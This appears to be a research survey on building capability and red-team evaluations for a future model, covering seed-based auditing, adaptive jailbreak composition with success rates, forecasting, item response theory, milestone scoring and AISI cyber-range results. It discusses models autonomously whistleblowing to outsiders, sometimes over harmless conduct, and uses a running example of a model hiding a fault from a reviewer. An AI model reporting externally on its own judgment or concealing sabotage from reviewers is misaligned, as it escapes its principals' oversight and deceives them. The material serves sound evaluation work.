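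A whistleblowing study within the pilot suggests how much a seed's wording matters. Researchers placed models as agents inside invented organisations, hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files and recorded whether the models reported it to outsiders. They then changed one feature of the scenario at a time for seven models. Removing the model's freedom to act on its own had the largest effect, cutting GPT-5's score, for example, from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Making the organisation's leaders innocent, or removing the wrongdoing altogether, also lowered scores, but less and with more variation. Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. If an expert had written only the original scenario, the scores would have looked like fixed properties of the models, when they depended heavily on a few details of the set-up. It is therefore better to ask experts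 for a few scenarios that each differ in one detail than for a single polished one.

Difficulty ratings are awkward to use with Petri because the expert rates the seed, while the target faces whatever the auditor makes of it. The auditor may invent a 50-line program and a timid manager in one run, then a 5,000-line program and a persuasive manager in the next. Builders can specify the program and the reviewer in the seed, leaving only the conversation to the auditor. They can also generate some tests from each seed and ask the experts to rate those.

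Petri 3.0 (2026) makes seeds easier to reuse on a new model because, according to Anthropic, it separates the auditor from the target and lets users adjust each on its own. A team could write and rate its seeds while N is in training, try them on M, and later switch to N and a stronger auditor without starting again. An add-on called Dish can run the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, which examines a single behaviour more closely. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, so that its results will seem neutral. The tests still depend on the auditor's ability.

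### Multiplying human-written tactics

A seed leaves the attacker to work out its own approach. Another method gives the attacker a large stock of human-written requests and tactics, which a program combines. WildTeaming, an earlier system, combined them at random. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stock of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics but adds a small neural network that learns which combinations work on a particular target.

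There are about 670 million ways to pair one request with one tactic, and more than 8 trillion ways to combine a request with two tactics, so no team could try them all. In each round, the program draws 500 combinations at random and scores them. For each combination the network predicts the average reward, μ, and how uncertain that prediction is, σ². The score is then a random draw from a normal distribution with those values:

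score ~ N(μ, σ²)

The program picks the combination with the highest score, the attacker turns it into a prompt, the target replies, and the judge's verdict trains the network. A combination can score highest because the network predicts it will work or because that prediction is very uncertain. One setting scales the uncertainty, so users can choose between exploring widely and exploiting what already works. The network represents each text by ten numbers that place similar texts close together, so one success also raises the estimates for similar untried combinations.

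Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts against each of three open models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of different requests among the successes.

| Target | Random combination | Learning, set to explore | Learning, set to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% (2,408) | 36% (3,021) | 57% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% (864) | 16% (1,321) | 45% (1,052) |
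| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% (1,763) | 25% (2,240) | 56% (1,900) |

The exploiting version had 4,500 successes against Llama-3-70B, compared with 876 for random combination, but it used only 22% more distinct requests, and those requests were more alike. The exploring version had about a third as many successes as the exploiting one but covered more distinct requests. The exploring version is probably the better choice for a first set of tests on an unknown model, since the builders don't yet know which weaknesses deserve attention.

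A team can also start using the method before the new model exists. When Zymet and colleagues trained the network on Mistral-7B and used it on Llama-3-70B without retraining, 18% of attempts succeeded with the exploring version and 25% with the exploiting one, against 9% for random combination. A team could train the network on M and have it ready for N. However, the experiment used only open models, and a frontier successor may differ from its predecessor in other ways. The success rates also depend on a single automatic judge, which Zymet and colleagues acknowledge may have produced errors in both directions.

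### When every test descends from the same seeds

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* concludes that adaptive systems now outperform manual prompt-writing and unguided sampling on both success rate and coverage. The experiment supports the comparison with unguided sampling, but it did not include a human red team. The program's coverage is also limited to the stock it starts with. Successful requests against Llama-3-70B fell into 14 groups, and Zymet and colleagues note that the topics reflect those in the original dataset. The system searched known kinds of harm more efficiently but was not designed to find new ones.

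People who reuse a dataset also inherit its definitions of harm. Ten of the 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study reused datasets, and they rarely questioned the categories. One who did removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with the labels. Another found that a dataset with over 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same actions reworded.

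Repetition of this kind makes a test set look larger than it is. If builders generate m tests from each seed, and ρ is the correlation between the results of tests from the same seed, then n tests carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the builders write 50 seeds and generate 100 tests from each. If results from the same seed have a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 tests give about as much information as 163 independent ones. If every test from a seed gave the same result, they would give only as much as 50. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people in one household is less informative than interviewing ten strangers. Adding variations makes the estimate for each seed more precise, but the builders need more seeds to learn how N behaves in other situations.

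Even this calculation depends on the seeds being a fair sample of the dangers, but they cover only the dangers the experts thought of. Testing N on a thousand versions of the dishonest manager seed will not show whether it would hide a fault to finish a task sooner when no manager is involved. The builders can reduce this problem by having several experts with different jobs, such as a programmer, a reviewer and a fraud investigator, write seeds independently.

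The builders can also add scenarios from real conversations. One participant in the interview study fixed 22 categories of risk before testing, while another collected users' attempts to misuse a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. Categories fixed in advance are easier to compare across models, but they can miss harms that nobody expected. Sorting real conversations can reveal such harms, though the categories then depend more on the researcher's interpretation. The builders could use both methods for N's tests, using conversations with M for the second.

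### How accurate expert forecasts have been

Test builders need to know how far to trust an expert who says a task will be too hard for the next model. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks subject experts and "superforecasters" (people who did well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) to predict AI capabilities. Most of the predictions are about benchmarks and dates, but rating a test's difficulty for an unfinished model requires similar judgement.

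Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most experts expected the AI capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. But when the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team in April 2025. Another of the capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats, had probably also arrived. A builder who had relied on the forecasts to rate tests for a 2026 model would probably have overestimated how difficult it would find problems like those in the Virology Capabilities Test.

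The Institute's regular panel made a similar mistake about programming. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader commented under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast of the best score was still clearly too low, and the Institute had also found underestimates on three older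 benchmarks.

The panel's more recent forecasts came closer. In April and May 2026, it predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The experts' median implies that task length doubles about every seven months from the start of the survey, which matches METR's older long-run trend. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. The experts may have been slow to accept that progress had sped up.

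Experts have also made large errors in the opposite direction. In a randomised trial, people attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of those with a language model to succeed, but 5% did. The median forecast for the internet-only group was 12%, and 7% succeeded. Superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology.

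| Quantity | Median or typical forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top virology team on a written test | after 2030 | by April 2025 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Longest task at 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3 h 6 min by 8 May |
| Success at laboratory tasks with a language model | 27% | 5% |

The forecasts were too low for models' performance on written tests and too high for people's performance in a laboratory with a model's help. These are only a few cases, but they suggest builders shouldn't correct for past errors by making every test harder. A test in which N solves problems on a screen probably needs to be harder than the experts suggest. A test of whether N helps an inexperienced person with physical work may need easier tasks, or credit for partial progress, to avoid a floor effect.

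The laboratory result also suggests that knowing a subject is different from being good at estimating probabilities. Specialists are still the right people to say which steps in a plan are difficult and what a dangerous answer looks like. To estimate N's chance of success, it is worth asking some experienced forecasters as well, and showing both groups the latest trend data.

### Collecting ratings that can be scored

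Individual experts are often wrong, so builders should collect ratings of each test from several experts before those experts discuss it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If we treat variation as variance, a typical expert's range is about 70% as wide as the whole panel's (the square root of one half). A builder who consulted one expert would therefore get a range that is too narrow, even if that expert was honest about being unsure. If the experts talk first and settle on a figure, the builder can't see how much they disagreed.

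Each expert should give a range as well as a central estimate. For a batch of similar programs, an expert might say that N will probably hide the fault in 40% of them, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 10% and 75%. A builder who sees a range this wide knows that the level needs more than one batch. If two experts' ranges don't overlap, they may have imagined different tasks, and the builder should ask for their reasons before averaging their estimates. Often the written scenario has left something out, such as whether the program's reviewer can run it or only read it.

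Once results arrive, the builder can score the ratings. For a single test that N either passes or fails, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

Suppose three reviewers give N a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of hiding a fault in a particular program, and N succeeds. Their scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, where lower is better. One program is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, since the third may have been lucky, but an average over several dozen is informative. An expert whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than someone who knows nothing about the subject and always answers 50%. If the experts are well calibrated, about 80% of the results should also fall inside their 80% ranges.

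The builders can start scoring the experts' ratings before N is available. They can ask the experts to rate the tests for M, run M, and compare the ratings with the results on the same day. This gives the experts practice and shows the builders who tends to rate too high or too low. The experts must not see M's results until their ratings are in, and they should not have helped to probe M on the same tests. An expert can know an existing model well and still misjudge how fast models improve, so a good record on M does not guarantee a good one on N, and the builders should keep the two scores separate. They should also keep separate records for written problems and for tests that involve helping a person, because past forecasts for the two erred in opposite directions.

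## Spreading tests across difficulty levels and measuring partial success

Trend forecasts and expert ratings give the builders of N's tests a range of plausible difficulty levels, but the builders can create only a limited number of tests. Putting them all at the most likely level risks a ceiling or floor effect, while spreading them over the whole range leaves only a few near N's actual level. The builders also have to decide how to record partial progress when N can't finish a task.

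### Dividing a fixed testing budget

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this choice with a mathematical model. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and give each point u on the scale a test sensitivity, r(u), which rises as evaluators put more or better tests there. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects the capability. Tests above the AI model's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance that the estimate comes out at or below a given level ŷ is:

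F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from ŷ to the true level

The integral adds up all the testing between the two levels. The estimate ends up at or below ŷ only if every test in that range misses, which becomes less likely as the evaluators add tests. With a sensitivity of 1.0, the tests covering one level all miss with probability exp(−1), or 37%, so they detect the capability with probability 63%.

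Suppose N's builders have a budget of 6 units, and each unit provides a sensitivity of 1.0 over one level. They think N is probably at level 6 but could be at level 10. The table compares three ways of allocating the budget.

| Sensitivity | N at level 6: chance of an estimate within one level | N at level 10: chance of detecting level 8 or above | N at level 10: average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
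| 1.0 on levels 0–6, none above | 0.63 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 on levels 0–6, 0.3 on levels 6–10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 on levels 0–10 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 8.3 |

If the builders test only up to level 6, the average estimate is 5.0 whether N is at level 6 or level 10, and they can't tell from the results which it is. Moving 1.2 units to the upper levels lowers the chance of a close estimate from 0.63 to 0.55 if N is at level 6, but gives them a 0.45 chance of detecting level 8 or above if N is at level 10. That seems worthwhile unless they are almost certain that N is no higher than level 6.

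They can do better still if they know something about N. If M has reached level 4 and N is very unlikely to be weaker, they can put all 6 units into levels 4 to 10, with a sensitivity of 1.0 throughout. The chance of a close estimate at level 6 is then 0.63 again, and the chance of detecting level 8 or above in a level-10 model rises to 0.86. When Bova and colleagues simulate testing over time, they similarly assume that later models keep the abilities of earlier ones, so new tests below the current estimate add nothing. In practice, a few easy tests are worth keeping, because if N fails them, something is probably wrong with the harness.

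Bova and colleagues also simulate what happens when evaluators stop building harder tests. They set a danger threshold at level 5 on a scale of 10. With a low but constant sensitivity, the evaluators had just under a 10% chance of never noticing that a model had crossed the threshold. When the sensitivity dropped to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rose to 40%, even though testing at the threshold had not changed. When nearly all the tests were above the threshold, the estimate lagged far behind as models approached the threshold and gave little warning. Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should cover both the levels near the current estimate and more severe ones. They add that evaluators who start late have to invest more in a shorter time and know less about where to aim their tests.

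### When danger does not fit on one scale

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluations are unlikely to meet their assumptions and that the sensitivity of an existing set of tests is hard to work out. The table is therefore a guide to the direction of the trade-off, but its probabilities are not predictions.

The single scale is probably the most serious simplification. N might be at level 8 in writing damaging faults and at level 3 in getting them past a reviewer. The highest detected level would then be 8, although N could do little harm if it needs both skills. A single scale could also understate the danger, since Bova and colleagues note that a combination of dangerous capabilities can be more severe than each of them alone. A separate scale for each skill would be more accurate, but the builders would have to divide the budget. If they split the 6 units equally among three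 skills and test each from level 4 to level 10, the chance of detecting level 8 or above in a given skill falls from 0.86 to 0.49. They therefore have good reason to decide from the threat model which skill matters most before they allocate any units.

The estimate also assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, which matters because it depends on a single result, the highest detection. If the judge wrongly records a success in 1% of cases, 100 tests above N's true level have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The builders should read the transcript behind the highest detection and repeat that test before they rely on it. The formula also treats misses as independent, which is unrealistic for tests that share a seed or a broken tool.

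Making one task harder in a single, known way is a practical alternative to a general danger scale. *RangeFactory* (2026) does this for cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI agent tries to carry out an attack. Its 1,148 automatically built ranges place each of 287 attack chains in four networks that differ in how much irrelevant equipment surrounds the targets. Going from no extra equipment to the largest amount lowered the success rates of four models by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. Giving the agents a list of the services on the target machines and their known weaknesses in advance had a larger effect. All four models did much better with the list, though even the best still failed on nearly half the ranges.

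N's builders could vary the repair tasks in the same way, pairing one program with a hurried reviewer, a careful reviewer, and a careful reviewer who can also run the program. If N's success drops between two versions, they know the change in reviewer caused it, whereas a drop between levels 6 and 7 on a general scale could have many causes.

### Piloting the tests on weaker models

However carefully the builders assign difficulty levels, some will be wrong. They can check them before N exists by running the tests on several weaker models, as well as on M, and estimating difficulty from the results. Exam designers do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of the people taking a test together with the difficulty of its questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, applies the theory to red teaming. The version it uses has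 two numbers for each test:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In the chapter, P is the chance that a model resists an attack. For a capability test, we can read it as the chance that the model completes the task. θ is the model's ability and b is the test's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, but METR uses the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty instead of estimating it from models' results.

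The same theory gives the amount of information that one test provides about a model's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

A test's information about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of success. It is largest when P is one half and approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1. Information adds up across tests, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

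A test might contain 50 repair tasks, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. If model M's ability is also 0, each task provides 0.56 units of information and the standard error of M's estimated ability is 0.19, which is precise enough to tell M from a slightly better model. If model N's ability is 3, it passes each task 99% of the time, each task provides about 0.02 units, and the standard error is 0.90. N would pass all 50 tasks more than half the time, and the results would then set only a minimum for its ability.

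| Model's ability minus test's difficulty | Chance of success | Information per test | Tests needed to match 50 with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 50 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 84 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 277 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 1,150 |

Writing 1,100 more easy tasks would be a poor use of time when 50 tasks of difficulty 3 would do as well. The table also suggests how far apart to place the levels. A test loses 40% of its information when its difficulty is one unit from the model's ability, and more than 80% when it is two units away. Placing groups of tests at difficulties 0, 2 and 4 keeps any model with an ability between 0 and 4 within one unit of the nearest group. The formula is symmetrical, so tests that are too hard lose information as quickly as tests that are too easy.

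A pilot has to include models of very different ability. If every pilot model fails a test, there is a floor effect, and the builders can't tell whether the test suits N or is far too hard for it. They can extend the range by giving M its best harness, more attempts or a hint that removes one step of the task. They can also ask human specialists to try the test, since a success would at least show that it has a solution. If weak models pass a test as often as strong ones, its discrimination is near zero, and the builders should check whether its scoring is faulty.

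Red teaming adds a complication, because the result depends on how the model responds to pressure as well as on its skill. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that adversarial robustness and ordinary ability often diverge, and gives each model a separate value for each:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Here θ₁ is ordinary ability, θ₂ is robustness, and a₁ and a₂ set how much each matters for a particular test. If ability and robustness are only weakly correlated across models, a pilot that calibrates the programming difficulty of N's tasks will reveal little about how much pressure the dishonest manager has to apply.

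The formula also lets a high value of one trait make up for a low value of the other. That doesn't suit a test in which N must be both willing and able to hide a fault, since more programming skill won't produce a hidden fault if N always refuses. The builders could instead record refusals separately and estimate programming difficulty only from runs in which the model tried. This avoids counting a refusal as a lack of skill, though it is less tidy and the models that try may not be typical.

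A set of tests also has to cover different kinds of faults, as well as different levels of difficulty. The textbook chapter compares two ways to use 50 hours of human work. Either 50 people each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks, or five experts each spend ten hours on a single kind. The broad group covers more failures, while the experts produce harder tests that can distinguish between very robust models. The chapter recommends writing down in advance how many tests each category needs and how difficult they should be. For N, this would prevent the team from ending up with 90 easy tests of one kind of fault and ten hard tests of another, which would make it impossible to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of fault.

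### Generating tests of a chosen difficulty

A pilot can only sort tests that already exist. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, use a language model to search for new ones that meet stated targets. They express the targets as numbers that a program can calculate from the accuracy of existing models on a set of questions:

difficulty = 1 − accuracy of the best model

separability = average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean

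If four models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the difficulty is 20% and the separability is 20 percentage points. If all four score zero, the difficulty is 100% but the separability is zero. A program that aimed only for difficulty would therefore tend to produce a floor effect. Li and colleagues add a third measure, novelty, which is high when the questions rank models differently from older benchmarks, and look for the topic with the highest total:

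total = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

The weights were chosen so that the three terms would have similar sizes. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes a small set of questions on each. Another model answers them, and GPT-4 is given that model's accuracy on each topic before proposing five more. After eight rounds, the program calculates the total for every topic, picks the topic with the best total and generates a larger set of questions on it. A run costs about $15.

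On history questions, difficulty rose from 0.10 for existing human-written tests to 0.44, and separability rose from 3.1 to 4.2 percentage points. Without feedback between rounds, difficulty reached only 0.26, so seeing earlier results helped GPT-4 find harder topics. The improvements did not hold in every field, although Li and colleagues write that they did. The multilingual questions were much easier than the human-written ones (0.11 against 0.61), and the mathematics questions separated the models less well (12.2 points against 17.8).

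A model that writes questions from its own knowledge can't easily write ones that are too hard for itself, which is a problem if the target will be stronger. Li and colleagues therefore give the question writer information that the tested models don't see, such as a Wikipedia article or a Python library that computes the answer. N's builders could similarly have a model break a working program, so that it knows the correct repair even if it couldn't have found it. This works less well for the question that matters most to them, because there is no answer key for whether a careful reviewer would miss a hidden fault.

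Wrong answer keys are a greater danger in a search for hard questions than in ordinary test writing. A question with a wrong key looks very hard because even the best model appears to fail it, so a search for difficulty will tend to favour such questions. Human checkers found mistakes in about 5% of the generated questions, a rate Li and colleagues consider similar to that of human-written datasets. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and the builders could mistake the missing 5% for room to improve.

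Questions that separate M from weaker models may all be easy for N. The builders could therefore keep a reserve of questions that a person has solved but every existing model fails, even though these questions have zero separability.

For safety tests, Li and colleagues dropped separability and searched only for harmful requests that models fail to refuse. On average, 38% of the resulting requests succeeded, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing safety datasets. This target is useful for finding weaknesses, but it lets the program choose requests that every model answers, which cannot show whether N is safer than M.

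### Measuring progress on tasks that no model completes

The hardest tests may still produce nothing but failures, and the builders will want to know how close the model came. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones, subtasks that the agent has to complete in order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain the method and test it. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure its success rate there, and multiply the rates:

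P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 2) × …

For N, the milestones might be finding a place for the fault, writing one that does damage, and disguising it. Suppose N's true success rate is 10% at each, so it completes the whole task once in a thousand runs. In 100 full runs, the builders have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. Only about ten runs would reach the second milestone and about one would reach the third, so the builders would learn almost nothing about disguise. If they instead run each milestone 100 times, they can expect about ten successes at each, and the product of the three measured rates will typically be within about 50% of the true figure. If each milestone takes about a third of the time of a full run, the 300 partial runs take about as long as 100 complete ones.

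The agent needs a starting point for the later milestones. Evaluators can use a human-written solution to the earlier milestones, as Phuong and colleagues did, or the agent's own solution from a run in which it passed them. A human solution is available even if the agent never passes the first milestone, but it may be tidier than anything the agent would produce or use an approach the agent finds hard to continue.

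Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly adapted from the GAIA benchmark, in which agents ran code and solved logic and mathematics problems. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should favour the method. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo for some easier ones, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in the right order, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When any run with a correct final answer counted as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

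The agents sometimes reached the answer by a route that the evaluators had not planned and the milestones did not cover, which can make the estimate too low. This error is likely to grow with the difficulty of the task, because large tasks usually have more solutions. For example, Højmark and colleagues note that an agent debugging a large codebase could reasonably start in several places. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test, so the builders should treat a milestone estimate for N as closer to a minimum than a maximum, and run as many complete attempts as they can alongside it.

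### Counting how much help a model needs

If the agent never passes a particular milestone, the product is zero and the milestone method gives no further information. For these cases Phuong and colleagues proposed the expert best-of-N method, in which "N" is simply the number of samples. At each step the agent produces several possible continuations, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th continuation counts as this much help from the expert:

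log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

Choosing the first continuation counts as 1 bit of help, the second about 2.6 and the third about 3.6. The i-th continuation is assigned a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), and these probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the expert's choices gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task alone. If the expert chooses the first, third and first continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 48, and the total help is about 5.6 bits.

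Højmark and colleagues point out that the method gives a step a probability of only one half even when the expert accepts the first continuation, although nearly every continuation may have been good enough. An agent that correctly completes a task of ten trivial steps would therefore get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. In their experiments on the same ten tasks, the method always underestimated the success rate, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the true rates. They conclude that the method is too unreliable for safety decisions.

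The expert's choices can still be useful without being converted into a probability. They show where the agent got stuck, and an agent that needs help only with disguising a fault is closer to success than one that needs help throughout. The method can also bring out rare behaviour without evaluators having to plan the route in advance. Its main practical disadvantage is that an expert has to read several continuations at every step, which would take far too long for thousands of tests.

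### When a failed attempt keeps its progress

A model's success rate on one attempt isn't enough to show how dangerous the model is in the hands of someone who can try many times, because the danger depends partly on what that person loses with each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that starts over after every failure with one that keeps the milestones it has passed.

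Suppose N has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones and can make 20 attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 6 million. If it keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the chance is about 1 in 23,000. In the repair example, N might lose its progress if the company restores the original program after rejecting a change, and keep it if the company lets N continue with its own draft.

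Whether a model keeps its progress after a failure also affects what evaluators can conclude when it fails at every milestone. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts such a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Their formula gave 169 attempts if every failure means starting again, and a computer-assisted proof raised this to 185. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is ten.

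Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the evaluators' prepared starting points, and that it can't skip a milestone or take another route. Højmark and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this for most tasks. The builders should at least record whether N could save its work between attempts, because without that record the same failures could support very different claims.

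### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a cyber range called The Last Ones, in which an agent must take over a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes grouping the steps into nine milestones to score partial progress. Unlike in Phuong and colleagues' method, the agent starts at the beginning and continues for as long as its computing budget allows, so a low score at a late milestone may only mean that few runs got that far.

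Until April 2026, no model had completed the range, so counting only complete attacks would have given every earlier model a score of zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of those models, still completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview then completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts.

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps was a useful warning, but it would have been difficult to turn into a forecast. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of runs, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished 30%. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but differences in difficulty between steps are a likely explanation.

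The average for Mythos Preview also hides a large difference between runs. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. One possible explanation is that a few steps near the middle are difficult, and Mythos Preview could often finish once it got past them. It is therefore better to publish how many runs reached each milestone than to report only the average. Evaluators could also start some runs just after the suspected obstacle, as in the milestone method, to find out whether a weaker model could complete the rest.

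These scores depend heavily on the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each doubling of the computing power used during an attack adds about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. The builders should compare N with M at the same budget, and a step count from a low-budget run is likely to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

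Partial results also help explain why a model fails to complete a test. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so AISI pointed out that the failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In later tests, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

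The Last Ones went from no complete successes to partly solved with a single model, and AISI expects ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Neither range has defenders, and an agent is not penalised for setting off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI plans to use ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would make the tests harder without adding steps.

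## Choosing and training an attacker when the target may be stronger

Even if a repair task is the right difficulty, the builders learn little about N's willingness to cheat unless the attacker can put N under real pressure. On AISI's cyber ranges the target works alone, so nobody has to persuade it of anything. In the repair example, a model plays the dishonest manager, and N may be more capable than any model the builders can find for that role. The capability gap is the attacker's measured capability minus the target's, so it is negative when the target is stronger. The builders need to know how quickly attacks stop working as the gap becomes negative, and how they can compensate.

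### How success falls as the target pulls ahead

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues measured this for attacks on safeguards. They used 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets, including closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which gave over 600 pairs. Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, making about 25 attempts per request. They compared four published attack methods. In some, the attacker refines a single message; in one, it builds up to the request over a conversation; and in one, it draws on a list of persuasion strategies. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and for each pair they kept the result of the best method. Safety-trained models often refuse to play the attacker, so they used versions without that training. These versions scored within 4 percentage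 points of the originals on general tests.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. The model they fitted to each target has two parts:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = kδ + b

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and δ is the capability gap. The logit stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale. A rise from 20% to 30% on MMLU-Pro adds 0.54 to a model's logit score, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, which seems reasonable because the last few questions are usually the hardest. The constant b sets how often an evenly matched attacker succeeds, and k sets how steeply success changes with the gap. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so the appendix replaces a result of no successes with half a success. With 50 requests, no successes would therefore count as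 a 1% success rate.

Panfilov and colleagues used a median curve with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 for their forecasts. Their strongest attacker scored 62% on MMLU-Pro, a logit of 0.49. A target scoring 45% has a logit of −0.20, so the gap is 0.69. The formula gives 1.73 × 0.69 − 0.79 = 0.40, which corresponds to a success rate of 60%. The third column of the table repeats this calculation for stronger targets.

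| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Success rate, published median curve | Success rate, middle values of the separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.69 | 60% | 90% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% | 48% |

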